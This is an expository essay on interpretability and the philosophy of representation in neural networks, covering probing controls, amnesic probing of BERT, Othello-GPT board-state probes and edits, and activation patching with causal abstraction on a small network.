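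Critics soon questioned whether the probe alone is responsible for memorising random tags. The vectors carry word identity, so a good score on random tags partly reflects what is in them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model for the tags, and the method got 74.5 percent of the random tags right. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measured the data needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which directly penalises a complicated probe.

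Researchers have nevertheless kept using control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for parts of speech, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports selectivity for newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Halfway through that model's layers, linear probes on Russian text had a selectivity of 0.67 for a word's inflection (its grammatical form) and 0.22 for its lexeme (the dictionary word it belongs to).

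The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the shuffled control, so they detected something besides position.

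### Taking part of speech out of BERT

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the tags. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove part-of-speech information from BERT to see whether it could still predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Like Hao and Linzen's method for grammatical number, INLP removes one probe's directions after another, but it continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common tag. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

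They first gave BERT the whole sentence and measured how often it recovered each word from that word's final vector. Accuracy was normally 94.1 percent. Removing the distinctions among 12 coarse tags lowered it to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions instead lowered it to 89.7 percent. With 45 fine tags, accuracy fell to 12.3 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for random directions.

When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, it lost accuracy mainly on small grammatical words. Its accuracy dropped from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. In some sentences BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a". This is roughly what one would expect if BERT used the tags, because a determiner tag leaves few candidates for a blank, whereas a noun tag leaves thousands.

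They also found information that BERT carried without seeming to use. A linear probe was 85.1 percent accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3 percent for guessing. Yet removing that information from the final layer didn't reduce the accuracy of word prediction. Earlier layers may have used it already. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage removal caused.

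The result for fine tags has held up less well. INLP removed 585 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which is hard to do without also removing other things. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and also tried two gentler methods. For each tag, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that tag. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the tags. The table gives BERT's accuracy at recovering visible words, which was 94.1 percent before any directions were removed.

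| Method | Fine tags removed | Random control | Coarse tags removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 12.3 | 56.5 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the repeat, INLP used 765 projections for the fine tags, and removing 765 random directions did even more damage, so that run gives no evidence that BERT uses fine tags. The gentler methods do provide evidence, because they remove only 45 directions and their random controls do almost no damage. BERT seems to depend on something closely tied to part of speech, but most of the original collapse probably came from removing other information as well.

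An intervention can also remove too little. Many researchers delete only the single direction that a probe uses. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this in networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In every case checked, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers use the first copy, the network fails even though $y$ is still available. If they use the second, the output stays the same even though the network needs $y$. So neither outcome shows whether the network needs the information.

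Jiang recommends INLP, with a random control of the same size. In two pretrained models, INLP removed 71 and 89 percent of relative accuracy on the task, while the random controls removed less than 3 percent. This fits with the BERT results better than it might seem, because these tasks had far fewer possible labels than the 45 fine tags, and INLP also beat its random control in the repeat on BERT with only 12 tags.

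The layer where a property is easiest to decode may not be the layer where it matters most. In all of Jiang's pretrained models, probes performed best several layers above the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. Elazar and colleagues had found a similar gap when they studied BERT's predictions of masked words. Removing information about coarse part-of-speech tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could extract the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

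The information a model carries and the information it uses can also diverge during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined two Pythia models at 19 points in training. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to tiny changes along the directions a part-of-speech probe used, compared with those a control probe used. In the third layer of the larger model, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. Probing only the finished model would not reveal this history. But sensitivity to tiny changes is weaker evidence of use than successfully removing the information, since it doesn't show what the model could do without it.

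### Harding's tests for use and misrepresentation

Removing too much or too little information makes the results hard to interpret, and Harding tries to define proper removal. She divides a network at the activation $h$ into the part that produces $h$ and the part that turns $h$ into an output. In her account, the network uses information about a property $Z$ if making $h$ less informative about $Z$ for the second part, while changing nothing else, makes the output worse.

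Nobody knows how the second part of the network decodes the information. Researchers can list every multiplication it performs, but they can't tell from the list which steps, if any, extract a word's part of speech. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins. Let $G_Z$ be the set of probes that plausibly resemble the ways the second part could decode $Z$. If the second part is linear, for instance, the probes should be linear too. She leaves open exactly which probes belong in the set.

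On her account, control tasks help narrow it down by excluding probes that succeed by memorising. This assumes that the network itself doesn't decode tags by memorising, which seems doubtful, since a large network may well store a lot about individual words.

Her "ablate" intervention $a$ has to satisfy two conditions. Every successful probe $g$ in $G_Z$ must become less certain about $Z$:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big).$$

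And for every other property $Y$, successful probes in $G_Y$ must give nearly the same predictions as before:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(h) \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

If such an intervention makes the output worse, the network was using the information about $Z$. In Jiang's example, deleting one copy of $y$ fails the test for ablation, because a probe can still predict $y$ from the other copy with the same confidence.

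Her "correct" intervention also leaves other properties alone, but it moves the probes towards the truth about $Z$ instead of towards uncertainty. If $p$ is the true distribution over labels, every successful probe in $G_Z$ must satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big).$$

If this improves the output, Harding says that $h$ misrepresented $Z$. To test whether a model rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it took "waltzes" for a verb, researchers would:

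1. train several probes for part of speech on the chosen activation, and others for properties such as number and tense;
2. change the activation until all the part-of-speech probes give "noun" a higher probability for "waltzes";
3. check that the other probes' predictions have barely moved;
4. see whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

If the probability doesn't rise, the explanation fails for that activation, though another part of the network might still have the word wrong.

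By these standards INLP is a rough tool. It considers only linear probes, and a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards. It also doesn't protect other properties, so removing one disturbs any other whose probe relies on overlapping directions. Some overlap is unavoidable once there are more properties than dimensions. Finally, INLP leaves its probes completely uncertain, when the definition requires only that they become less certain. Harding still thinks INLP gives useful coarse evidence. Mean projection and LEACE disturb other properties less, but both are also linear.

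Other methods change information instead of removing it, which brings them closer to the "correct" intervention. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) presents one such method, and Hao and Linzen's reversal of grammatical number is another. Harding also suggests adjusting an activation in small steps while penalizing any change in the predictions of probes for other properties.

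No experiment can control for every other property, so Harding would control for those that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour. Whether an activation represents a property is then a matter of degree, and the threshold depends on what researchers want to explain. If two properties are too closely correlated to separate, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activation represents. These concessions fit the deflationary reading well, though someone who thinks content is real could also accept that it is sometimes vague.

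### Which of the criteria need content

Both the information criterion and the use criterion are compatible with the functional reading, because neither requires a vector to be true or false. The information criterion concerns only how vectors and tags vary together. The use criterion requires a measure of quality to judge whether an output is worse, but researchers supply that measure themselves, just as the annotators supplied the tags.

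The same kind of experiment tests for misrepresentation, but a claim of misrepresentation goes beyond the functional reading. Someone who holds that reading can report that moving the vector at "waltzes" to the noun side made "grammatical" more probable. Saying that the original vector misrepresented the word adds that it *should* have been on the noun side. In Harding's test, that standard comes from the researchers' labels and their measure of success. Making it a standard for BERT's own states requires a theory of content such as Shea's, and on that theory it matters that training never rewarded BERT for matching anyone's tags.

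The definition also has odd results when taken literally. Suppose all the probes already give "noun" a probability of 90 percent, and raising it to 99 percent slightly improves the output. By the definition, the original vector misrepresented the word, though most people would say it represented the word correctly but with some uncertainty. Or suppose the vector is firmly on the verb side but later layers compensate, so moving it toward "noun" makes the output worse. By the definition, the vector does not misrepresent the word. Cases like these show why a test for error must be based on a theory of representation.

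Even a complete theory of this kind would be about parts of the network rather than the whole model. Harding writes, "I'm concerned only with subpersonal representations", so an activation in BERT could pass all her tests for representing part of speech without BERT believing that "waltzes" is a noun.

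## Othello-GPT and the content of a decoded board state

Board games provide a clearer standard of correctness than part-of-speech tags do. The rules of Othello determine where every disc is after any sequence of moves, so researchers can compare a probe's output with the actual board position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a network trained only to continue lists of moves also keeps track of the board.

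### A network that never saw a board

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. Black goes first. Each player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, and the legal moves depend on the current colours.

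Othello-GPT is a smaller model of the kind behind chatbots, with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no board, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5. In new games, the move to which it assigned the highest probability was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. When they left out of the training data every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, the error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

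Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 is then between two black discs and turns black, although the token "D5" appears nowhere in the list of moves. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. To see whether the activations carried information about such changes, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 percent of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 26.7 percent in an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks, got only 1.7 percent wrong in the best layer, compared with about 25 percent in an untrained network.

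A nonlinear probe might be working out the board state itself. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine that the activations record only the moves, and that the probe has learned the rules and uses them to derive the board. The comparison with the untrained network is some evidence against this, because an untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, yet the probes couldn't recover the board from it. But training might have made the moves easier to read, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the caution.

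The edits are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. They repeated this in every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back unedited information from earlier moves. In the example, they might change D5 back to white. That would make C6 illegal for White and B5, D3 and F5 legal, while C4 and E6 would stay legal. If the network uses the state that the probe decodes, its predictions should change to match.

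In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's top *N* moves with the *N* legal moves on the edited board, and counted the missing moves and the wrongly included ones. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have led to the edited board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The board with D5 changed back to white is also impossible to reach, because Black's opening move always leaves just one white disc.

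### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had done badly because the researchers labelled each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the current player. Linear probes on the same network then reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the colour labels.

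A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

$$c = m \times t.$$

If the activations store $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover colour, because that requires multiplying them and the probe can only add. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. So the earlier nonlinear probes probably did some of the computation themselves, but only this last small step. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the new labels revealed more about how the network arranges its information than about what that information is.

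They also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

High accuracy could still have a simpler source than keeping track of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier does if it knows which player placed each disc but ignores every flip. For colours, it got 80 percent of squares right, more than the 74 percent that a linear probe got from Othello-GPT's activations. For "mine" and "theirs", the classifier got about 81 percent and the linear probe about 99 percent. If $F$ is the accuracy without flips and $A$ is the probe's accuracy, the probe achieves

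$$\frac{A-F}{1-F}$$

of the improvement that was possible. Garg's figure is −30 percent for the linear colour probe and 92 percent for the linear "mine" and "theirs" probe. The activations therefore carry information about flips, which nobody can get from a list of moves without something equivalent to the rules.

### The board, the legal moves or the list of moves

Given these results, the state decoded at D5 could be about at least three things: the disc on D5, the legal moves (which are all the network has to predict), or the list of moves played (which is all the network receives). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the choice as one between superficial statistics and an internal representation of the board, but a network could go well beyond superficial statistics and still track only what matters for legality.

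Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested that possibility. They had found that a network could predict planetary orbits almost perfectly and yet, after further training to predict the force on each planet, imply a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. For Othello, they trained five kinds of network on lists of moves. They then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 labelled examples, and recorded which labels it gave to other lists. They did this with 100 sets of examples. If $\hat m(x)$ is the label the network gives to list $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board that $x$ leads to, their two measures are

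$$P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad 1-P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big),$$

rescaled so that 1 is ideal. A network that generalises by board would give two lists the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and would treat different boards independently. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to answer ordinary questions about the board. The table compares a transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, with and without earlier training on Othello moves.

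| Test of the transformer | No earlier training | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the same board alike | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishes different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs (accuracy) | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half (accuracy) | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edges (accuracy) | 96.7% | 99.6% |

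Training on moves made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. It was worse at telling apart pairs of boards with the same legal moves (a score of 0.458) than pairs with different ones (0.625). The other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba networks, which don't use attention, to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true board.

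That is evidence for the second candidate, but the last three rows of the table are evidence against its strongest form. Two boards can have the same legal moves while different players are ahead, so a network that kept only the legal moves would have little advantage in learning to count discs, whereas the transformer had a large advantage. The probes on Othello-GPT also decode nearly every disc, including many that presumably don't affect the next move.

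The tests also measure how a network generalises when its weights change, which the edits do not measure. A network might compute the board state in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves in its later layers, and then learn new labels mainly from the later layers. The scores also depend on the amount of training. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose to 0.853, while its score for treating the same board alike fell to 0.578.

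*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sums up earlier research as showing such a two-step process, first the board and then the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that this doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than all 64 squares, and this became more common towards the end. Simpler shortcuts may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors per case, so the network seems to combine several methods.

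The third candidate is harder to rule out, because the rules make every fact about the board equivalent to some fact about the list of moves. In the easiest case, a square outside the central four is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" directions point almost opposite to what the first layer writes when a token does appear, so the state could mean either "D3 is empty" or "D3 is not in the list". For a disc's colour, the equivalent fact about the list is so complicated that any brief statement of it would describe a board. This is a good reason to interpret the state as being about the board, though Egan could accept it as a reason for choosing a gloss.

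Unreachable boards provide another reason. No list of legal moves leads to the board with D5 changed back to white, so the edited states can't all be true of any such list. A defender of the third candidate can say the edit made the states inconsistent with one another, but still needs the board to explain why those states lead to B5, D3 and F5.

"The board" cannot mean a physical object here, since a program generated the training games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects the network to the game through "bridge principles", which include the convention that assigns each token to a square. If researchers instead assigned every token to the diametrically opposite square, every legal game would still be legal and every probe and edit would work as before, but the internal state for D5 would now be the state for E4. Nothing inside the network makes one assignment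 more correct than the other.

Comparing networks doesn't help much with this problem. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) aligns activations between models from seven families of language model, and presents the results as more direct evidence of a world model than probes provide. Landau and Keren, responding to a similar argument about larger models, object that alignment can show that models organise information similarly, but not what the information is about. Networks that learn from games with the same rules might well become similar whichever of the three candidates is correct.

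### A wrong board or a wrong label

The choice of content matters most when a state seems to be mistaken, as Fodor's disjunction problem shows. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen illustrate the problem with someone who sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. If the person's state means "horse, or cow at night", they made no mistake.

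The same problem arises often in Othello-GPT. If a probe is right about 99.6 percent of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right on only $0.996^{64}$, or about 77 percent, of boards. Suppose it reports "yours" for a disc that is actually "mine". There are at least three explanations:

- The network's state is wrong about the disc.
- The probe has misread the state. One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue makes this point about a "cat" detector that also responds to raccoons, since the fault may lie in the researchers' tool.
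- The label is wrong. The state is about something narrower, such as whether the disc makes a move legal, and it is right about that.

When a probe decodes a disc as "yours" but it is really "mine", the network's moves can help show whether the network or the probe is wrong. If the network favours moves that would be legal only if the disc were "yours", the probe probably hasn't misread the internal state. By Harding's test for misrepresentation, editing that state towards "mine" should then improve the moves. If the moves are right anyway, the disc may not affect which moves are legal, the network may not be using the state, or the probe may be wrong. Wrong decoded boards paired with the right legal moves, as with the Mamba networks, leave all three explanations open.

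Later layers can also undo a wrong state. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour in one layer, but a probe on the next layer decoded the original colour. The change lasted only after they repeated it in later layers. The network may have been correcting a mistake, but the next layer could also have brought in unedited information from earlier moves, much as BERT could use intact copies of a subject's number.

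### What training selected the states for

One answer to the disjunction problem is that a state's content depends on what it is *for*. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped creatures' ancestors survive. A heart that stops is therefore malfunctioning. Petersen suggests that a state can likewise have the function of indicating horses, and malfunction when a cow sets it off. Wentworth adds that interpretability researchers would then need to study what training optimised an activation to do, as well as what it does now. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models meets this sort of condition, and on Shea's theory, learning can also supply the function. On this view, the state for D5 in Othello-GPT would be about the disc because tracking the disc led to better predictions.

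Petersen also raises the difficulty that a language model may be doing its task well when it writes a false sentence, because that task is to predict the next token. Similarly, Othello-GPT's training scored only its moves, so it did not penalize a board state for being wrong about a disc that affected no legal move.

One reply is an analogy with the heart. Natural selection didn't favor pumping for its own sake either, but pumping is still the heart's function because that is how hearts contributed to survival. Tracking discs could likewise be a state's function if that is how the state contributed to predicting moves, and the edits are good evidence that it does contribute in this way. The reply is weaker for discs that seldom matter, and for late positions where the network finds the legal moves before it computes the board state. In these cases, training seems to support at most a function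 of tracking discs *when they affect legality*, which lies somewhere between the first and second candidates.

Selection may not eliminate the disjunction either. Another reader of the dialogue points out that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against confusing one with a horse. The same problem arises for the version of Othello-GPT that never trained on games opening with C5. If one of its states is wrong about a disc in such a game, it is unclear whether training selected the state to track the disc or to track it only in games with other openings. A defender can answer that the disc explains why the state was useful, while the opening doesn't. That seems right, but it makes content depend partly on which explanation is best, and Egan would say that the researcher's interests help determine that.

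### Errors in what a state leads to

A third reader rejects the appeal to purpose and looks for the error in a person's further predictions. If the person confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow, they were wrong. If they thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, perhaps their state just meant "horse or cow at night".

Researchers could apply this standard to Othello-GPT without knowing anything about its training. After the edit to D5, the network should give B5 a high probability, though B5 is illegal in the actual game. The edited state counts as mistaken because it has led to a bad prediction.

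But this standard again ties the content to legal moves. A person with a torch can check the animal in many ways, whereas Othello-GPT only predicts moves. If a state is wrong about a disc that doesn't affect those predictions, this standard doesn't count that as an error. One could include predictions later in the game, when the disc might matter. But Othello-GPT computes new activations at each move, with access to the whole list of moves, rather than carrying a single board forward and updating it, so a wrong disc at one move need not cause an error ten moves later.

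### What the edits settle

On the functional reading, the edits show that the activations contain a state for each square that depends on the moves so far, and that changing this state alters the predicted moves almost exactly as changing the disc would alter the legal ones. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state, and it would be hard to explain if the probes had computed the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as changing the model's "belief state of the board". One could also describe them as putting the network into the state that a different board usually produces, and every measurement would be the same.

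Whether these states have content depends on things that the edits don't test. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, which Landau and Keren discuss, lightning accidentally creates Swampman, an exact copy of a person. Strictly historical theories of content imply that Swampman's brain states have none. Shea accepts that they have none at first, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman learned from success and failure. Similarly, an untrained network's random weights could happen to match Othello-GPT's. On a theory like Shea's, that network's states would have no content yet, but by the standard of further predictions, they could already be mistaken. No edit could show which view is right, because every edit would have the same effect on both networks.

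## Activation patching in a network small enough to check by hand

Othello-GPT is too large for anyone to trace an edit by hand through every multiplication in its eight layers, so doubts about what its states mean might only reflect ignorance of how it works. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output, small enough to check every patch by hand. If it is still uncertain what that network's states mean after every patch has been checked, the uncertainty can't come from missing measurements.

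### The task and the weights

The four inputs form two pairs, and the task is to decide whether the pairs agree, meaning both are matched or both are unmatched. Psychologists give a version of this task to children and animals. A child shown a diamond and a square next to a smiling face and a frowning face should say the pairs agree, because each pair contains two different things.

An obvious method uses two intermediate results. Let $B_1$ be 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if not, and let $B_2$ be defined the same way for the last two. The output $C$ is 1 ("agree") if $B_1 = B_2$, and 0 ("disagree") otherwise. Geiger and colleagues treat this method as a small circuit and ask whether the network implements it.

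The network takes four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1 in what follows. Its first layer of hidden units computes

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\ h_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3),\end{aligned}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer and the output are

$$\begin{aligned}k_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4), & k_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\\ k_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), & k_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4),\\ y&=\mathrm{ReLU}(k_1+k_2-0.99\,k_3-0.99\,k_4).\end{aligned}$$

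The weights are the numbers that multiply each term, here 1, −1 and −0.99.

An output of zero means "agree" and a positive output means "disagree". The weights on $k_3$ and $k_4$ must be negative, even if a copy of the paper shows them without minus signs. With positive weights, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, which means "disagree", although both pairs are unmatched. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a larger version of the network, and its formula has minus signs in the corresponding places.

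The first two hidden units hold the positive part of $x_1 - x_2$ and of $x_2 - x_1$, so they add up to the difference between the first two inputs. Call this difference $p$, and call the difference between the last two inputs $q$. The next layer computes the positive parts of $p - q$ and $q - p$, along with $p$ and $q$ themselves. The whole network therefore reduces to

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - 0.99\,(p+q)\big).$$

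| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matched | matched | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree |
| unmatched | matched | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | disagree |
| matched | unmatched | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | disagree |
| unmatched | unmatched | 1 | 1 | 0 | agree |

In the last row, the sum before the final ReLU is −1.98. Each of the sixteen possible inputs falls under one of these four cases, so the network's output is always correct.

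### Patching the first pair

The base input is (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so all the hidden units are zero and the answer is "agree". The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives $h$ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The patch copies the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run and leaves the other two unchanged. The next layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer changes to "disagree". The circuit gives the same answer when $B_1$ is set to 0 and $B_2$ stays at 1.

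This patch is a weak test, because it recreates the source input's entire hidden layer. A base input of (1, 1, 0, 1) is more informative. Its second pair is unmatched, so the network answers "disagree" before the patch. Copying in the same two numbers gives $h$ = (1, 0, 0, 1), and the answer becomes "agree". These numbers produced "disagree" in the earlier run, so their effect depends on the second pair, just as the effect of $B_1$ depends on $B_2$.

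An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while fixing some variable at the value it has on a source input. Activation patching does this to a network (causal tracing, which researchers use to look for the place where a model recalls a fact, is a relative of it), but one can do the same to a circuit or a computer program. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching results:

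$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the circuit after the corresponding intervention, and $\tau$ maps states of the network to states of the circuit. In this case, $\tau$ sets $B_1$ to 1 when the first two hidden units are equal, sets $B_2$ to 1 when the other two are equal, and does not depend on the second hidden layer.

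With sixteen base inputs and sixteen source inputs, there are 256 ways to patch each pair of hidden units, and 4,096 ways to patch both pairs from separate sources. The output depends only on $p$ and $q$, and the table covers every combination of the two, so there is no need to try every patch. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches on which the network and the circuit give the same answer, and here it is 100 percent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers who study large models aim in practice for an approximate abstraction.

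Trained networks also rarely keep one variable in one group of units. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which two hidden units store two inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Each unit then holds a mixture of both inputs, and patching either unit alone changes a bit of both. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a rotation $R$ while the network's weights stay fixed. It rotates both activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

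$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to swap, and training adjusts $R$ until the patched network gives the answers the circuit predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies the method to a network that learned the matching task from examples. The search did not find the circuit in groups of units but found it after a rotation.

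### How a hidden state could inherit content

So far, "matched" has meant only that two numbers are equal, and nothing in the network has been true or false. Geiger and colleagues add content by supposing that the last two inputs stand for facial expressions and that the output stands for yes or no. $B_2$'s place in the circuit then gives it a content such as "those two faces have the same expression". The third and fourth hidden units implement $B_2$, so together they inherit that content. They meet Harding's three criteria, including the possibility of error. If both faces are smiling and someone sets $B_2$ to 0, that state is wrong and leads to a wrong answer if $B_1$ is right.

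The proposal assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, and Geiger and colleagues set aside the question of how they get it. The network's structure doesn't determine even the contents "same" and "different", so the assumption has to supply these as well as the subject matter, the faces or shapes.

Suppose that 1 stands for a smile and 0 for a frown at every input. When the third and fourth hidden units are equal, the last two faces have the same expression. Suppose instead that the convention is reversed at the second and fourth inputs only, so that 1 stands for a frown there. The inputs (1, 1) in the second pair now stand for a smile and a frown, and equal hidden units mean that the faces differ. The network still solves the task perfectly, because reversing one face in each pair turns matched pairs into unmatched ones and vice versa, which doesn't change whether the two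 pairs agree. The weights, activations and patching results all stay the same, but the content that the hidden state inherits changes from "same" to "different".

Geiger and colleagues note, without committing themselves to the view, that some philosophers think a state's content is nothing more than its causal role. The reversed inputs are a problem for that view if "causal role" covers only what happens inside the network. A defender could extend the role to include the faces that cause the inputs, but patching the network gives no evidence about that part of the role.

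Only explanations that appeal to content therefore presuppose the proviso. Researchers can carry out the patches and report their results without it. If the proviso holds, causal abstraction explains how content could spread from a network's inputs and outputs to the units between them, but not how the inputs and outputs get their content.

The proviso is easy to grant for a child, since a long history connects the states of her visual system to faces. For a language model, granting it assumes much of what is in dispute. If the tokens "Eiffel Tower" already refer to the tower, a state in the middle of the model could inherit content about where the tower is. If they are only strings that tend to come before other strings, the state could at most inherit content about text. As before, patching the middle of the model can't show which is true.

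### One network, several circuits

Even after the content of the inputs is settled, more than one circuit may fit the network. The first two hidden units are (1, 0) when the first input is larger and (0, 1) when the second is larger. We could therefore replace $B_1$ with a variable that has three values, "first larger", "second larger" and "equal", and the new circuit would also pass every test. The state (1, 0) might then mean "the first is larger" instead of "the two differ".

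The network's structure favours "the two differ". The second layer uses only the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the rest of the network responds to (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* borrows the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. The same reasoning supports the variable with two values.

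Trained networks are a harder case because they rarely fit a circuit perfectly. Suppose a network follows the circuit except that one unmatched pair puts it into the state that matched pairs normally produce, and it answers wrongly. A second circuit, with this exception built in, fits the network exactly. In that circuit the state means "matched, or this one odd pair", so there is no error to explain, although we would like to say that the network misrepresented the pair as matched. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, and a strict reading of the theory favours the circuit with the exception.

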